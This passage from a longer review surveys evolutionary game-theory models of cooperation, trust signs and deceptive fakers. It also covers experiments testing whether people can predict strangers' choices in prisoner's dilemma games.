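which is one half when M is zero and approaches 1 as M grows. If both agree to play, the agent finds out whether the partner cooperated (F = 1) or defected (F = 0), and it changes each weight by

λ·(F − Pr)·xᵢ,

where λ is the learning rate, set at 0.1. A partner who behaves exactly as expected changes nothing. A surprise changes the weights of the signs which that partner displayed most strongly.

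Suppose Rose learns in this way. She gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two signs, openness about stains and care with addresses, and w₀ is −0.5. A stranger scores 0.9 for openness and 0.2 for care, so M is 0.05 and she trusts him with a probability of 0.51. When he cheats her, the weight on openness falls by 0.046 and the weight on care by only 0.010, because he had shown little care.

Learning by this rule is gradual. After that one experience, Rose would still trust an identical stranger with a probability of 0.50. If every later stranger with the same scores also cheated, and w₀ did not change, she would need about 50 bad games before that probability fell to 0.2. She would play less often as she grew more suspicious, so those games would take her around 180 meetings.

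The agents in this model are not simply cooperators or defectors. The basic payoffs are 2 for cheating a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for withdrawing, −1 for mutual defection and −2 for being cheated. Two traits modify them. An agent with an aversion to exploiting others, α, subtracts it from the payoff for cheating, while an agent with an altruistic tendency, β, adds it to the payoff for being cheated. If an agent believes that its partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth more to it than defecting by

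p(α − 1) + (1 − p)(β − 1).

An agent with α = 2 and β = 0 is a conditional cooperator. At Janssen's settings, it cooperates about 96 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident in its partner, but about 17 percent of the time when it is 30 percent confident. An agent with neither trait cooperates about 2 percent of the time, whatever it expects. How agents read signs therefore affects both whether they play and whether they then cooperate, so an honest agent with unconvincing signs may be avoided or cheated.

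New agents with random traits and weights replace those whose accumulated income is zero or negative. Janssen notes that this rule works against cooperators, who are most likely to lose money. Even so, he found in the 2008 model that a population could evolve into conditional cooperators with high levels of cooperation, in line with what people do in experiments. The result also held with significant levels of mutation and error.

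But cooperation in the 2008 model required 20 or more signs. To see why the number matters, suppose that half of all strangers are cooperators, that they score 0.3 standard deviations higher than defectors on each sign on average, and that the signs are independent. An agent adds up each stranger's scores and accepts those whose total is above the midpoint between the two groups' averages. With one sign, it accepts 56% of cooperators and 44% of defectors, and under Janssen's basic payoffs a cooperator using this rule loses 0.28 per meeting. With ten signs, the rates are 68% and 32%, and the loss is 0.08. With 20, they are 75% and 25%, and the cooperator gains 0.03. Many weak signs can therefore support a useful judgement if learners weight them sensibly.

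The 2006 version also included a reputation score like eBay's, which agents treated as one more sign. When it was the only sign, cooperation disappeared if victims reported cheats less than about 30 percent of the time. With ten other signs, agents could recognise trustworthy partners even when few victims complained. Janssen suggests that something similar may happen on eBay, where buyers and sellers can also judge one another from emails and phone calls.

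Janssen's signs are no easier to fake than Macy and Sato's signals. When an agent enters the population, the program draws its signs so that some correlate with its aversion to exploiting others. Agents have to discover these correlations, but a cheat cannot choose its signs. Mutation and error don't take the place of fakers either, because random mistakes don't become more frequent when agents trust a sign more.

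Janssen's learning rule could in principle cope with a sign that cheats had begun to copy. Each bad experience would lower that sign's weight, so the others would count for relatively more. But a cooperator would probably lose a lot while learning. If she needed 50 bad games to become properly suspicious, as in Rose's example, she would lose 100, because each game leaves her 2 worse off than withdrawing.

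### When agents choose their own signs

In *Learning to Trust* (Birk, 2001), 100 agents each learnt which label to display, how much to invest in a group project, and which labels to prefer in others. The labels meant nothing at first. The agents played in groups of ten, formed partly according to these preferences, and could not refuse to take part. Cooperation emerged, but it was fragile. Once most agents trusted certain labels, some learnt to show a trusted label and contribute nothing, and others learnt to do the same. As this became common, it no longer benefited them, and cooperation recovered.

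The models differ in what they allow cheats to do:

| Model | Can agents fake signs? | What learners learn from | Can agents refuse to play? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macy and Skvoretz | Yes, some strategies feign trustworthiness | The success or failure of their rules | Yes | Trust forms among neighbours and spreads to strangers, depending on the exit payoff and embeddedness |
| Macy and Sato | No, signals are only noisy | Their own payoffs and their neighbours' success | Yes | Agents can learn to read strangers at moderate mobility, but the result is sensitive to how they learn |
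| Janssen | No, signs follow from an agent's traits | The partner's choice in each game played | Yes | High cooperation if agents show 20 or more signs |
| Birk | Yes, agents choose their labels | Payoffs from group games | No | Cooperation emerges, breaks down when deceptive labels pay, and recovers |

Birk's agents had no exit option, so a victim who had learnt to distrust a label could still end up in a group with someone who displayed it. An exit option would have let victims protect themselves sooner, but cheats could still have looked for another label that others trusted.

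## What happens when the fakers learn too?

The agents in Birk's simulation copied trusted labels until those labels were no longer trusted. Game theorists had already studied this kind of cycle one step at a time, starting with the simpler question of how a few cooperators could find one another in a population of defectors.

### The secret handshake

In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) imagined mutants with a "secret handshake", a sign that doesn't lower their fitness and that nobody else displays. The mutants cooperate with anyone who shows the sign and defect against everyone else. They do as well as any other defector against the rest of the population and better when they meet each other, so they spread.

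Robson's argument is about games with several stable outcomes, some better for everyone than others. The handshake moves a population from a worse stable outcome to a better one. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, only defection is stable, because someone who copies the handshake can cheat the people who trust it. *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) adds such fakers, along with a handshake that reduces its user's payoff.

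The caps payoffs show how the cycle works. The table leaves out the exit option and sets the cost of the handshake at 0.5.

| Almost everyone is | Each gets | Who does better | They get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain defector | 2 | Handshakers who meet each other | 4.5 |
| A handshaker | 4.5 | A faker who copies the handshake | 7.5 |
| A faker | 1.5 | A plain defector | 2 |

The first step is the hardest, because a lone handshaker among defectors gets only 1.5. Making the sign lowers his payoff, and nobody returns it. Handshakers overtake defectors only once they make up more than a sixth of the population, which can happen by chance if the population is small. They then spread until fakers appear. When few handshakers are left to cheat, the sign is useless to the fakers but still lowers their payoff, so plain defectors replace them.

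The old handshake can then work again, because nobody is using it. If using it had no downside, fakers would have had no reason to give it up, and cooperators would have needed a new sign.

In the version published in 2001, Wiseman and Yilankaya show that even as mutations become vanishingly rare, the population spends a positive fraction of its time cooperating. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods. It generally did best when the payoff for mutual cooperation was far higher than for mutual defection and only slightly lower than for cheating a cooperator. Surprisingly, in some cases a higher payoff for cheating led to more cooperation.

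An exit option would change where the cycle starts. People who have learnt to refuse every offer get 3. Handshakers get 4.5 with each other and 2.5 otherwise, so they do better than the people who refuse only when they make up more than a quarter of the population.

### How fast each side moves

Fakers have the easier task because a faker benefits from copying a trusted sign even if nobody else copies it, while a cooperator who adopts a new sign gains nothing until she meets someone who recognises it.

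Fakers spread much faster than handshakers. Suppose giving the handshake doesn't lower a player's payoff, people can't refuse to play, they meet at random, and they have offspring in proportion to their payoffs. If one defector in a thousand becomes a handshaker, handshakers need about 680 generations to reach half the population, because at first they hardly ever meet each other. If one handshaker in a thousand then becomes a faker, fakers reach half the population in about 14 generations.

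The order can reverse when offspring stay near their parents. If a quarter of everyone's meetings are then with their own type and the rest are random, handshakers need about 19 generations and fakers about 26, because handshakers gain from meeting each other, while fakers only cheat each other.

Fakers also catch up sooner if the sign is easy to notice and produce, and if they gain a lot by cheating. Cooperators move on to a new sign sooner if they quickly find out which partners were honest and have plenty of unused signs to choose from. But if a cooperator drops the old sign before others have learnt the new one, honest people will stop trusting her.

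### A supply of new signs

Jansen and van Baalen (2006), in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics*, modelled a green-beard effect with many beard colours, in which altruists help others whose beards match their own. When colour and altruism were always inherited together, the population was highly unstable and altruism died out. When the two were only loosely linked, many colours coexisted and altruism survived, even if neighbours were only weakly clustered.

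A tight link between altruism and colour leaves altruists stuck with their colour after cheats have acquired it, even though it seems to make colour a better sign. With a looser link, some of the altruists' offspring inherit a different colour, which few cheats yet have. But if the link is too loose, colour no longer helps altruists find one another.

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, gave 1,800 agents a choice of 100 signs, each with a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5. The signs mean nothing in themselves. Each agent inherits a tendency to display certain signs and a rule for each sign on whether to cooperate with a partner who shows it. In each generation, every agent plays one prisoner's dilemma with a random partner. An agent gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both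 defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. More successful agents have more offspring, and mutations occasionally change an agent's signs or its responses.

Over 100,000 generations, cooperation survived but defection remained more common. The most common outcome was one agent cooperating and the other defecting, while mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. Signs spread if they brought agents enough cooperation to make up for the burden of displaying them. They then attracted exploiters and became less common as other signs spread. Cooperation did best when responses mutated slowly and signs at a moderate rate, because agents could then keep useful responses and still discover new signs.

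Abolhasani and colleagues also tried to reproduce these results with equations that track only population averages. If partners cooperate with an average probability of x, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting changes its payoff by

(3 − 5)x + (0 − 1)(1 − x) = −(1 + x).

This is always negative, so cooperation disappeared. It survived when they added a bonus of 1.4(1 − ρ) for cooperating with someone whose sign makes up a share ρ of all signs displayed, and a smaller bonus for displaying a rare sign. The first bonus outweighs the loss for a very rare sign as long as x is below 0.4, but it never does so for a sign whose share exceeds about 29 percent.

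The full simulation has no such bonus, but a new sign may have a similar advantage. The first agents to display it are probably mostly close relatives that respond to it in the same way, and exploiters have not yet gathered around it. Abolhasani and colleagues chose the size of the bonus to fit, so their equations show that protecting rare signs would be enough to sustain some cooperation, but not how strong the protection really is. When they put the agents on a grid, where each played only with its four neighbours, cooperation rose substantially.

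### When deception has a price

In *Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014), fakers lose γ points in every game by disguising themselves. They compete with plain defectors, who are undisguised, and with cooperators, who recognise a plain defector with probability p but never recognise a faker. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 1 + r, and the cooperator gets −r. Both players get 0 if both defect, including when a cooperator recognises a plain defector and defects as well.

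If everyone can meet everyone, fakers beat cooperators when γ is less than r. Plain defectors beat fakers, because the two get nothing from each other and the disguise lowers the fakers' payoff. Cooperators beat plain defectors if they can reliably recognise the defectors. With r = 0.3 and p = 0.9, all three types can coexist if γ is between about 0.04 and 0.3.

Szolnoki and Perc mainly studied players on a grid who tend to imitate more successful neighbours. Cooperators spread into areas held by plain defectors, plain defectors into areas held by fakers, and fakers into areas held by cooperators.

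In this cycle, fakers could benefit from a higher cost of deception. With r = 0.3 and p = 1, raising the cost hurt the fakers at first, but then their share grew until the plain defectors had died out. Plain defectors exploit fakers, so when the cost limited the spread of fakers, plain defectors had fewer to exploit. Once the plain defectors were gone, fakers could survive alongside cooperators. The fakers disappeared too only when γ was above about 0.4, leaving only cooperators.

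Better detection didn't always help the cooperators either. When γ was 0.2, raising p above a certain point reduced the number of plain defectors, but fakers took their place and the share of cooperators hardly changed. In a cycle, weakening one type can help it by weakening its rivals more. A similar effect may explain Wiseman and Yilankaya's finding that a higher reward for cheating sometimes increased cooperation.

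### Deceivers and mind readers

Cooperators in that model cannot get better at spotting fakers. In *“Machiavellian” Intelligence as a Basis for the Evolution of Cooperative Dispositions*, Orbell, Morikawa and colleagues (2004) simulated the evolution of both sides' skills. Agents differ in how well they convince others that they will cooperate, how well they see through such attempts, and how strongly they are disposed to cooperate. The first two abilities are useful only to agents that can choose their partners, as *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* points out.

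In the simulations, selection for these "Machiavellian" abilities allowed cooperative dispositions to spread, even under conditions unfavourable to cooperation. It could also raise a population's average cooperativeness to a high level. The successful combination was a strong ability to deceive and detect deception, modest mistrust and a strong disposition to cooperate.

Skill at deception can go with honesty because honest people also have to persuade others to trust them. At Rose's original hit rate of 0.8 and false acceptance rate of 0.2, cooperators gain 0.34 per meeting and defectors break even. If everyone becomes more persuasive and the rates rise to 0.9 and 0.3, cooperators gain 0.36 and defectors gain 0.25. If everyone then gets better at detecting deception and the false acceptance rate falls to 0.1, cooperators gain 0.66 and defectors lose 0.25. Greater persuasiveness alone mostly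 helps defectors, but combined with better detection it can help cooperators more.

Orbell and Morikawa's team distinguish "rationality in action" from "rationality in design", with the latter meaning how well an animal's attributes fit its environment. Defecting is the more profitable action in any one game, but a mind disposed to cooperate can still be the better design if it does well over a lifetime of choosing partners and being chosen.

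### Free riding and free riders

A population can have high cooperation but few cooperators. *The problem of opportunity* (Goodman, 2023) distinguishes free riding, which is a behaviour, from free riders, who are people inclined to do it. In a town where the post office tracks every parcel, all 100 cap traders might post their caps, even though 80 of them would keep the caps if the tracking failed. Those 80 are still free riders, although the tracking stops them from free riding.

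In each of Goodman's three models, 100 agents play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. They can't refuse to play, but cooperators practise strong reciprocity, which means they cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors even when they lose by it. Mutual cooperation raises each agent's chance of reproducing by 0.1. Cheating a cooperator raises the cheater's chance by 0.2 and lowers the cooperator's by 0.1. Punishing a defector lowers the punisher's chance by 0.1 and the defector's by 0.4.

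The second model adds mimics, Goodman's name for fakers. Every agent has one score for mimicry and another for sensitivity to mimicry. A mimic cheats if its mimicry is more than twice its partner's sensitivity, and otherwise cooperates for that round. In the third model, some mimics become covert. Their mimicry only has to exceed their partner's sensitivity for them to cheat, and they escape punishment because the partner never finds out. They even punish other defectors.

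| Model | Share of actions that are cooperative | Who makes up the population |
|---|---|---|
| No mimics | Nearly 100% | Almost all cooperators |
| Open mimics | Median 82% | More defectors than cooperators |
| Covert mimics | Median 60% | At most times, almost all defectors |

Strong reciprocity therefore keeps most actions cooperative even when there are open mimics. But cooperators no longer fill the population, and covert mimics replace them almost entirely.

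The percentages depend heavily on the rule that mimics cooperate when they can't fool their partners. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a population made up only of open mimics would cooperate 75 percent of the time, and one of only covert mimics 50 percent. Covert mimics also face an easier test than open ones, so secrecy alone can't explain the fall from 82 to 60 percent. These rules don't affect Goodman's main point, that observers can't infer people's preferences from how often they cooperate. He cites an experiment in which people could divide a sum of money with someone else, and just under half gave up a tenth of it to leave with the rest without the other person knowing.

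Goodman suggests that covert cheating may stay limited because people can't imitate a trick they can't see. Secrecy would then slow the spread of fakers, but it also makes them harder to learn to spot, because victims who never find out they were cheated can't learn from it. Reliable enforcement also deprives detectors of practice. In the town with tracked parcels, everyone would trade honestly with Rose, so she couldn't learn which signs distinguish the 20 cooperators from the rest.

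### When nobody checks

In *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, Hartvigsen (2026) studied players who believe whatever they hear. In the main simulations, 1,600 players on a grid play tit-for-tat with their four neighbours, but they rely on each neighbour to report its own last move, so a player that has just defected can claim to have cooperated. The probability of telling the truth evolves through mutations of 0.05 up or down. Each player is also either a cooperator or a defector. This type doesn't mutate, and it matters only until the player has a last move to report.

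In populations that started with an even mixture of types, truthful cooperators took over if players initially told the truth at least 75 percent of the time, and lying defectors took over if they did so less than about 70 percent of the time. A truthful cooperator ended up with 24 points from eight games and a lying defector with 20, while players got only 8 where everyone simply defected. Liars did better than that because each of them cheated its neighbours in four games and was cheated in the other four.

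Hartvigsen concludes that if we want widespread cooperation, we might hope that no more than a quarter of the population lies. The exact figure means little for people who can check what others tell them. Hartvigsen is also inconsistent about how safe a truthful population is, writing in one place that a single lying defector can invade any community and in another that invaders failed to take over truthful cooperators.

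### What decides the outcome

The models reach different outcomes mainly because they make different assumptions about what fakers pay and how cooperators can respond.

| Outcome | Assumptions that lead to it | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable cooperation | Faking costs more than it gains, or cheating a cooperator does not pay | Szolnoki and Perc's grid when deception is expensive; some of the games Robson's argument covers |
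| A mixture with some exploitation | New signs keep appearing, or fakers cooperate when they can't fool a partner | Abolhasani and colleagues; Goodman |
| Cycles | Faking pays while cooperators are common, but plain defectors do better than fakers once they are rare | Wiseman and Yilankaya; Szolnoki and Perc when deception is cheap |
| Collapse | Cooperators can't change their sign, or nobody checks whether others are lying | Jansen and van Baalen with a tight link; Hartvigsen when lying is common |

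Whether a population shows a cycle or a steady mixture can depend on how many signs it uses. A population that relies on one sign that works 40 percent of the time alternates between trust and distrust. With 100 such signs rising and falling independently, overall cooperation stays fairly level, even though no single sign remains reliable for long.

Most of these models also leave out the exit option. With that option, cooperators lose less when a sign stops being reliable, because they can stay out while they look for another sign.

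## Can people tell cooperators from defectors?

In models of deception, the modeller chooses how good the agents are at detection. Cooperators on Szolnoki and Perc's grid, for example, recognise a plain defector with a fixed probability. To measure how good people are, experimenters let strangers meet, ask them to predict one another's choices in a prisoner's dilemma, and compare the predictions with the choices. Players in most of these experiments can't refuse to play, so predicting that a partner will cooperate stands in for agreeing to play with him.

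### Strangers who know a game is coming

Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the best-known experiment in 1993. Ninety-nine students talked in groups of three for 30 minutes. They knew they would each then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, for payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and nothing. They could promise to cooperate but didn't have to keep the promise, so students who meant to defect had good reason to seem honest. The students still predicted one another's choices better than chance. In 2002 the economist Jeannette Brosig reported the same result for pairs who talked for ten minutes.

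In *We can see inside* (2016), Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay reanalysed Brosig's data and ran three similar experiments. They pooled the results with those of Frank's team and of Reed and colleagues, who also collected predictions in their experiment on smiling.

They measure accuracy with an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If we count a prediction of cooperation as an acceptance, the ratio is

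[h / (1 − h)] / [f / (1 − f)].

Judges who can't tell cooperators from defectors predict cooperation equally often for both, so their odds ratio is 1. A judge who predicts cooperation for 60 percent of cooperators and 40 percent of defectors has an odds ratio of 2.25. Unlike the percentage of correct guesses, the odds ratio doesn't rise just because most people cooperate.

| Experiment | People | Minutes of contact | Group size | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
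|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 99 | 30 | 3 | Above 1 |
| Brosig | 143 | 10 | 2 | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Reed and colleagues | 158 | 10 | 2 | Above 1 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 | 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 | 3 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 | 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
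| All six pooled | 702 | | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

These figures leave out people who said they would defect. Their partners always believed them, so including them would have made the predictions look more accurate.

Five of the six experiments found better-than-chance accuracy, and the pooled ratio is clearly above 1, though Sparks and colleagues class it as a small effect. The results vary more than sampling error would explain, so the pooled ratio averages over rather different situations. Study 1, the exception, had the largest groups, which gave each person less time with each partner. Study 3 had the highest of the four individual ratios in the table, but it was the only one of the six experiments in which players' choices did not stay secret, so some players may have been protecting their reputations. Without study 3, the pooled ratio is 1.99.

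Already knowing a partner did not reliably help people predict what that partner would do. The few acquainted pairs in Brosig's experiment predicted each other perfectly, but acquainted pairs in study 1 were right 70 percent of the time, slightly below the chance level of 74.5 percent.

### A game that nobody expected

Manson and colleagues recruited 105 students for what they called a study of small talk and had them chat for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three strangers. The students did not know until afterward that they would play a prisoner's dilemma. For each partner, a student had $3 to keep or hand over, and the experimenters doubled any money handed over. Students cooperated in 66 percent of their decisions. They then guessed what the other two had done to them and to each other, earning $1 for each correct guess.

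Two more groups of students later watched the conversations on video and made the same guesses. One group learnt about the game before watching and the other only afterwards.

| Who guessed | Guesses | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, about choices affecting themselves | 206 | 53% | 52% |
| Participants, about choices between the other two | 206 | 54% | 57% |
| Viewers who learnt of the game afterwards | 409 | 56% | 51% |
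| Viewers who knew of the game beforehand | 411 | 52% | 50% |

The chance level here is the accuracy judges would reach if they predicted cooperation just as often but picked the people at random. Only the viewers who learnt of the game afterwards came close to doing significantly better than chance. This result came entirely from the 29 who watched people of the opposite sex. Manson and colleagues had not predicted this, and suspect that those viewers paid closer attention. Always guessing "cooperate" would have been right 66 percent of the time, which is better than all four sets of guesses.

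The counts for participants guessing about their own partners imply an odds ratio of about 1.0. A rough 95 percent interval, which ignores that each student made two guesses, runs from 0.6 to 1.9. The experiment is therefore hard to reconcile with an ability as strong as the pooled odds ratio of 2.19 implies, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one.

Six people, two participants and four viewers, guessed at almost every decision, and they agreed with one another no more often than they would have by chance. If they had all relied on the same visible sign, even a misleading one, their guesses would have tended to match.

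The experiment also tested four gestures. The psychologist David DeSteno and colleagues had reported in 2012 that people who crossed their arms, leaned back, and touched their hands and face while talking to a stranger were less generous in a later game. When a humanoid robot made the same gestures, people expected it to be less generous too. Manson and colleagues used DeSteno's coding instructions to count the gestures in their own videos. Students who defected against both partners made the gestures about as often as students who cooperated with both, and none of the judges relied on these gestures.

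DeSteno's participants met in pairs, so a person who leaned back was leaning away from their future partner. In the other experiment they met in groups of three, where it is less clear whom a gesture concerns. DeSteno's game also offered five levels of generosity instead of two. But his team had picked the four gestures from a list of twelve because they fitted the data, and had no theory of why only these four should matter. There are 495 ways to choose four gestures from twelve, so some combination might well have predicted generosity in one sample by luck.

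The students differed in ways that a good judge could have used. More than 90 percent made the same choice towards both partners. Those who grew up in wealthier areas cooperated more often, and students were more likely to cooperate with attractive partners. Students who scored high on a test of callousness and manipulativeness were more likely to defect against someone who had often interrupted them, or with whom they had found nothing in common. Yet once the researchers controlled for the judges' own choices, the judges expected these high scorers to be more cooperative than others. Manson and colleagues take this as support for the view that such people come across as charming. They conclude that there were cues to see, but that the participants had a poor theory of who defects.

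### Judges who preferred defectors

Judges can also do worse than chance, like the students without feedback who tended to pick partners who had never cooperated. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, the working paper by Misha Myagkov and John Orbell that reports this, also models how it could happen. The probability P that a judge correctly predicts another person's choice depends on three skills:

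- A is the judge's skill at reading intentions.
- B1 is the other person's skill at convincing the judge when they really do intend to cooperate.
- B2 is their skill at convincing the judge when they intend to defect.

A better judge is more accurate about everyone. Persuasion makes the judge more accurate about cooperators, who are telling the truth, and less accurate about defectors, who are lying. If the judge's skill (A) equals the defector's (B2), the two cancel out, and the judge's accuracy (P) falls to Pb, the base level that a judge with no skill would achieve. Honest persuasion raises P by as much as the same amount of deception lowers it.

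We can translate these skills into the two rates that matter for cooperators. Suppose Pb is 0.5 and each point of skill is worth 0.1. Then

h = 0.5 + 0.1(A + B1) and f = 0.5 + 0.1(B2 − A).

Let A and B1 both be 1. If B2 is 2, the hit rate is 0.7 and the false acceptance rate is 0.6. Defectors fool the judge more often than not, but cooperators still do better. If B2 is 4, the false acceptance rate rises to 0.8 and the judge prefers defectors. In the general model, judges prefer defectors if

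Pb − P(A, B2) > P(A, B1) − Pb.

This can happen only if B2 is the largest of the three skills, and as the example shows, even that may not be enough.

Myagkov and Orbell tested the model on 234 students in 21 sessions. In each session, the students wore numbers and sat in two groups in full view of one another, but could not talk. They played for points towards class credit. The first five games were with anonymous partners and showed how often each student tended to cooperate. The students then chose partners from the other group, first freely, then by taking turns picking from those who were left, and finally by making sealed bids.

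In the table, the figure before each slash comes from the first set of sessions and the figure after it from the second.

| | Never cooperated in the first five games | Cooperated once or twice | Cooperated at least three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 99 / 73 | 20 / 15 | 13 / 14 |
| Nobody chose them when choice was free | 7% / 8% | 15% / 3% | 23% / 21% |
| Judges picked them in the first half when taking turns | 56% / 62% | 38% / 20% | 19% / 21% |
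| They attracted an above-average bid | 54% / 59% | 38% / 33% | 46% / 21% |

Judges bid more for students who had never cooperated, even though these students would almost certainly cheat them. The most cooperative students were about three times as likely to go unchosen as those who had never cooperated. The early games had given the researchers an accurate picture of who cooperated. When choice was free, the strong cooperators in the first set cooperated 22 times out of 26, while the students who had never cooperated did so 16 times out of 185.

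Myagkov and Orbell had expected judges to perform at chance. They conclude that defectors are better at deceiving than cooperators are at conveying the truth or judges are at reading either group. But they measured only whom the judges chose, not how anyone tried to persuade them. Defectors may have happened to be better looking or more popular, which could have attracted judges without any deception. The students came from the same classes, so some may have known one another.

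The evidence is also thin. The 23 and 21 percent figures come from 6 cases out of 26 and 6 out of 28, because there were only 13 and 14 strong cooperators and each could be chosen in two games. Combining both sets gives 12 out of 54 for strong cooperators and 25 out of 331 for students who never cooperated. The gap is large, but the cases are not independent, and the undated paper reports no significance tests.

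Its counts are also puzzling. If each judge chose one partner, there were as many choices as people to choose from, so the people chosen more than once could not outnumber those never chosen. Yet in the first set, the paper reports 43 people chosen more than once and 25 never chosen. Either some judges picked several partners or the tables contain a mistake. For now, the experiment is better evidence that silent observation is unreliable than that defectors are especially good at deceiving people.

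### Faces and short clips

People have even less information when they judge a stranger from a photograph. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, used a game in which only the second player could cheat. The first player had 12 Swiss francs and could either keep them all, which was a kind of exit option, or send 10 to the second player, whose photograph was on the screen. The experimenters tripled any money sent, and the second player could return any amount from nothing to 30 francs.

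The 31 people in the photographs had returned 6.78 francs on average, so sending money usually led to a loss. The 56 students who saw the original photographs still sent money 54 percent of the time, and they were no more likely to send it to people who had returned more. Over the whole game they made 257 francs from these decisions. They would have made 260 by choosing at random and 310 by never sending anything.

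Another 75 students saw photographs that software had subtly altered to make the face look more or less trustworthy. The odds that they sent money were 2.7 times as high for the more trustworthy-looking faces. A trustworthy-looking face is therefore an advantage to anyone who has one, honest or not. In a second experiment, 266 students earned money for accurate predictions instead of playing. Their predictions were no better than chance, whether or not the photographs showed hair and other features around the face.

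In earlier studies, people judging from faces were right about 55 percent of the time. Jaeger and colleagues point out that many of these studies used the same photographs, and that some deliberately chose the faces judges had found easiest. Their own study used photographs of 31 young people with neutral expressions, taken after they had made their choices. Such photographs are a fair test of whether a face reveals character, but they don't test Frank's theory, which is about emotions that show while a person is being tempted.

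In a later experiment, a camera filmed 94 students just before each choice they made in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each could split $10 or take it all. Then 422 people recruited online guessed what each player had done. Some saw a silent clip of two or three seconds, some a photograph, some only the word "male" or "female", and some only a number.

In the first round, 74.5 percent of players chose to split. The four groups of raters together guessed "split" for about 60 percent of these players and for 55 percent of those who took all. Overall they were right about 56 percent of the time, but they would have been right 74.5 percent of the time if they had guessed "split" for everyone. Clips were no more useful than photographs, and there was no evidence that raters learned anything useful from photographs beyond the player's sex. Knowing a player's sex helped here because 86 percent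 of the women split, compared with 61 percent of the men. It would not have helped in the experiment by Orbell and colleagues, where women and men cooperated about equally often.

The raters became more accurate in the second round, after they had learnt what each pair did in the first. Knowing a single past choice helped them more than seeing the face did.

Contestants play the same game for high stakes on television shows such as *Golden Balls* and *Friend or Foe*. They split 53 percent of the time, which suggests that some people cooperate even when large sums are at stake. Young men split less often than young women. The online raters had expected 54 percent of the students to split, which was close to the television rate but about 20 points below the laboratory rate. People may have a good idea of how honest strangers are in general and still misjudge a particular group.

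### Why the results differ

People in the six pooled experiments knew about the game and could discuss it, unlike those in most of the experiments where detection failed. *Altruists with Green Beards* notes that the evidence for detection comes from face-to-face meetings in which people can make promises. Such meetings change behaviour as well as reveal it. Meeting and talking raises cooperation in social dilemmas by about 40 percentage points on average.

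Discussion could make people predictable even if nobody can read character. Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect their partner to. Suppose Rose and Bill talk about the swap. If they come away confident that they have a deal, each expects the other to post a cap, so both do. If the conversation goes badly, each expects to be cheated and keeps the cap. Either way, both predict correctly because they know how the conversation went. *Altruists with Green Beards* argues that conditional cooperation is what makes choices in the experiments predictable.

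Promises can't explain every accurate prediction. DeSteno's participants did not know that a game would follow, yet those who had talked face to face predicted one another better than those who had chatted online. Kikuchi and colleagues had strangers talk about a neutral topic before an unannounced game, and those who were generally trusting made accurate predictions. In study 1 by Sparks and colleagues, people could discuss the game but still predicted no better than chance.

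Announcing the game gives defectors a reason to pretend, which could make them harder to spot, but it also gives honest people a reason to show their intentions and everyone a reason to ask questions. The benefit seems to require that the people talking know about the game. In the experiment by Manson and colleagues, the informed viewers knew what to look for, but the people they watched did not know there was anything to reveal, and the viewers did no better than the participants.

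The announcement also changes what a judge has to detect. If Bill promises to post his cap, Rose has to decide whether he is lying. If they chat about the weather and find out only later that they can trade, he hasn't lied or planned anything, so she has to judge what kind of person he is. Manson and colleagues regard these as different tasks, and someone can be good at one and bad at the other. Sparks and colleagues reply, in effect, that the announced game is the one that matters, because a defector who doesn't know about the game has little reason to seem cooperative. This is a strong point about faking, since an unannounced game tests only whether people can read a disposition through ordinary noise, not whether they can read it when defectors are trying to hide it.

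Playing the game may also affect how well people judge their partners. In the small-talk experiment, 87 percent of participants' guesses about a partner matched what they had just done to that partner. They seem to have projected their own choices onto their partners. If partners' choices are unrelated and 66 percent of people cooperate, someone who always projects is right 55 percent of the time, close to the 53 percent that participants achieved. But some participants may instead have defected because they expected to be cheated. Viewers had made no choice to project, which may be why some of them did better. Reed and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for predictions before players chose. But DeSteno's participants chose first, as Manson's did, and still predicted accurately, so the order of the questions cannot be the whole explanation either.

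Studies seem to disagree partly because some report only the percentage of correct guesses, which is hard to compare when base rates of cooperation differ. A score of 56 percent is above chance if judges predict cooperation about half the time, but poor if three quarters of people cooperate, because guessing "cooperate" every time would score 75 percent. Odds ratios avoid this problem, but they still differ, from about 1.0 (no better than chance) for participants after small talk to 2.19 for people who knew about the game.

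The chance to discuss the game most likely explains this difference. But none of these experiments varied only whether people could discuss the game, and the small-talk study also had shorter conversations than some of the others.

### Is that accurate enough?

For cooperators to come out ahead, their false acceptance rate has to stay below the break-even limits worked out for the caps example. The table applies those formulas to the measured accuracies, assuming that 66 percent of strangers are cooperators, as in the small-talk experiment. An odds ratio fits many combinations of h and f, so the pooled result appears twice, once for a judge who makes both kinds of error equally often and once for a more trusting one. (People in the experiments by Sparks and colleagues tended to predict too much cooperation.)

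| Judges | h | f | Cooperators beat defectors while f is below | Cooperator's gain | Defector's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled result, balanced judge | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Pooled result, trusting judge | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.81 |
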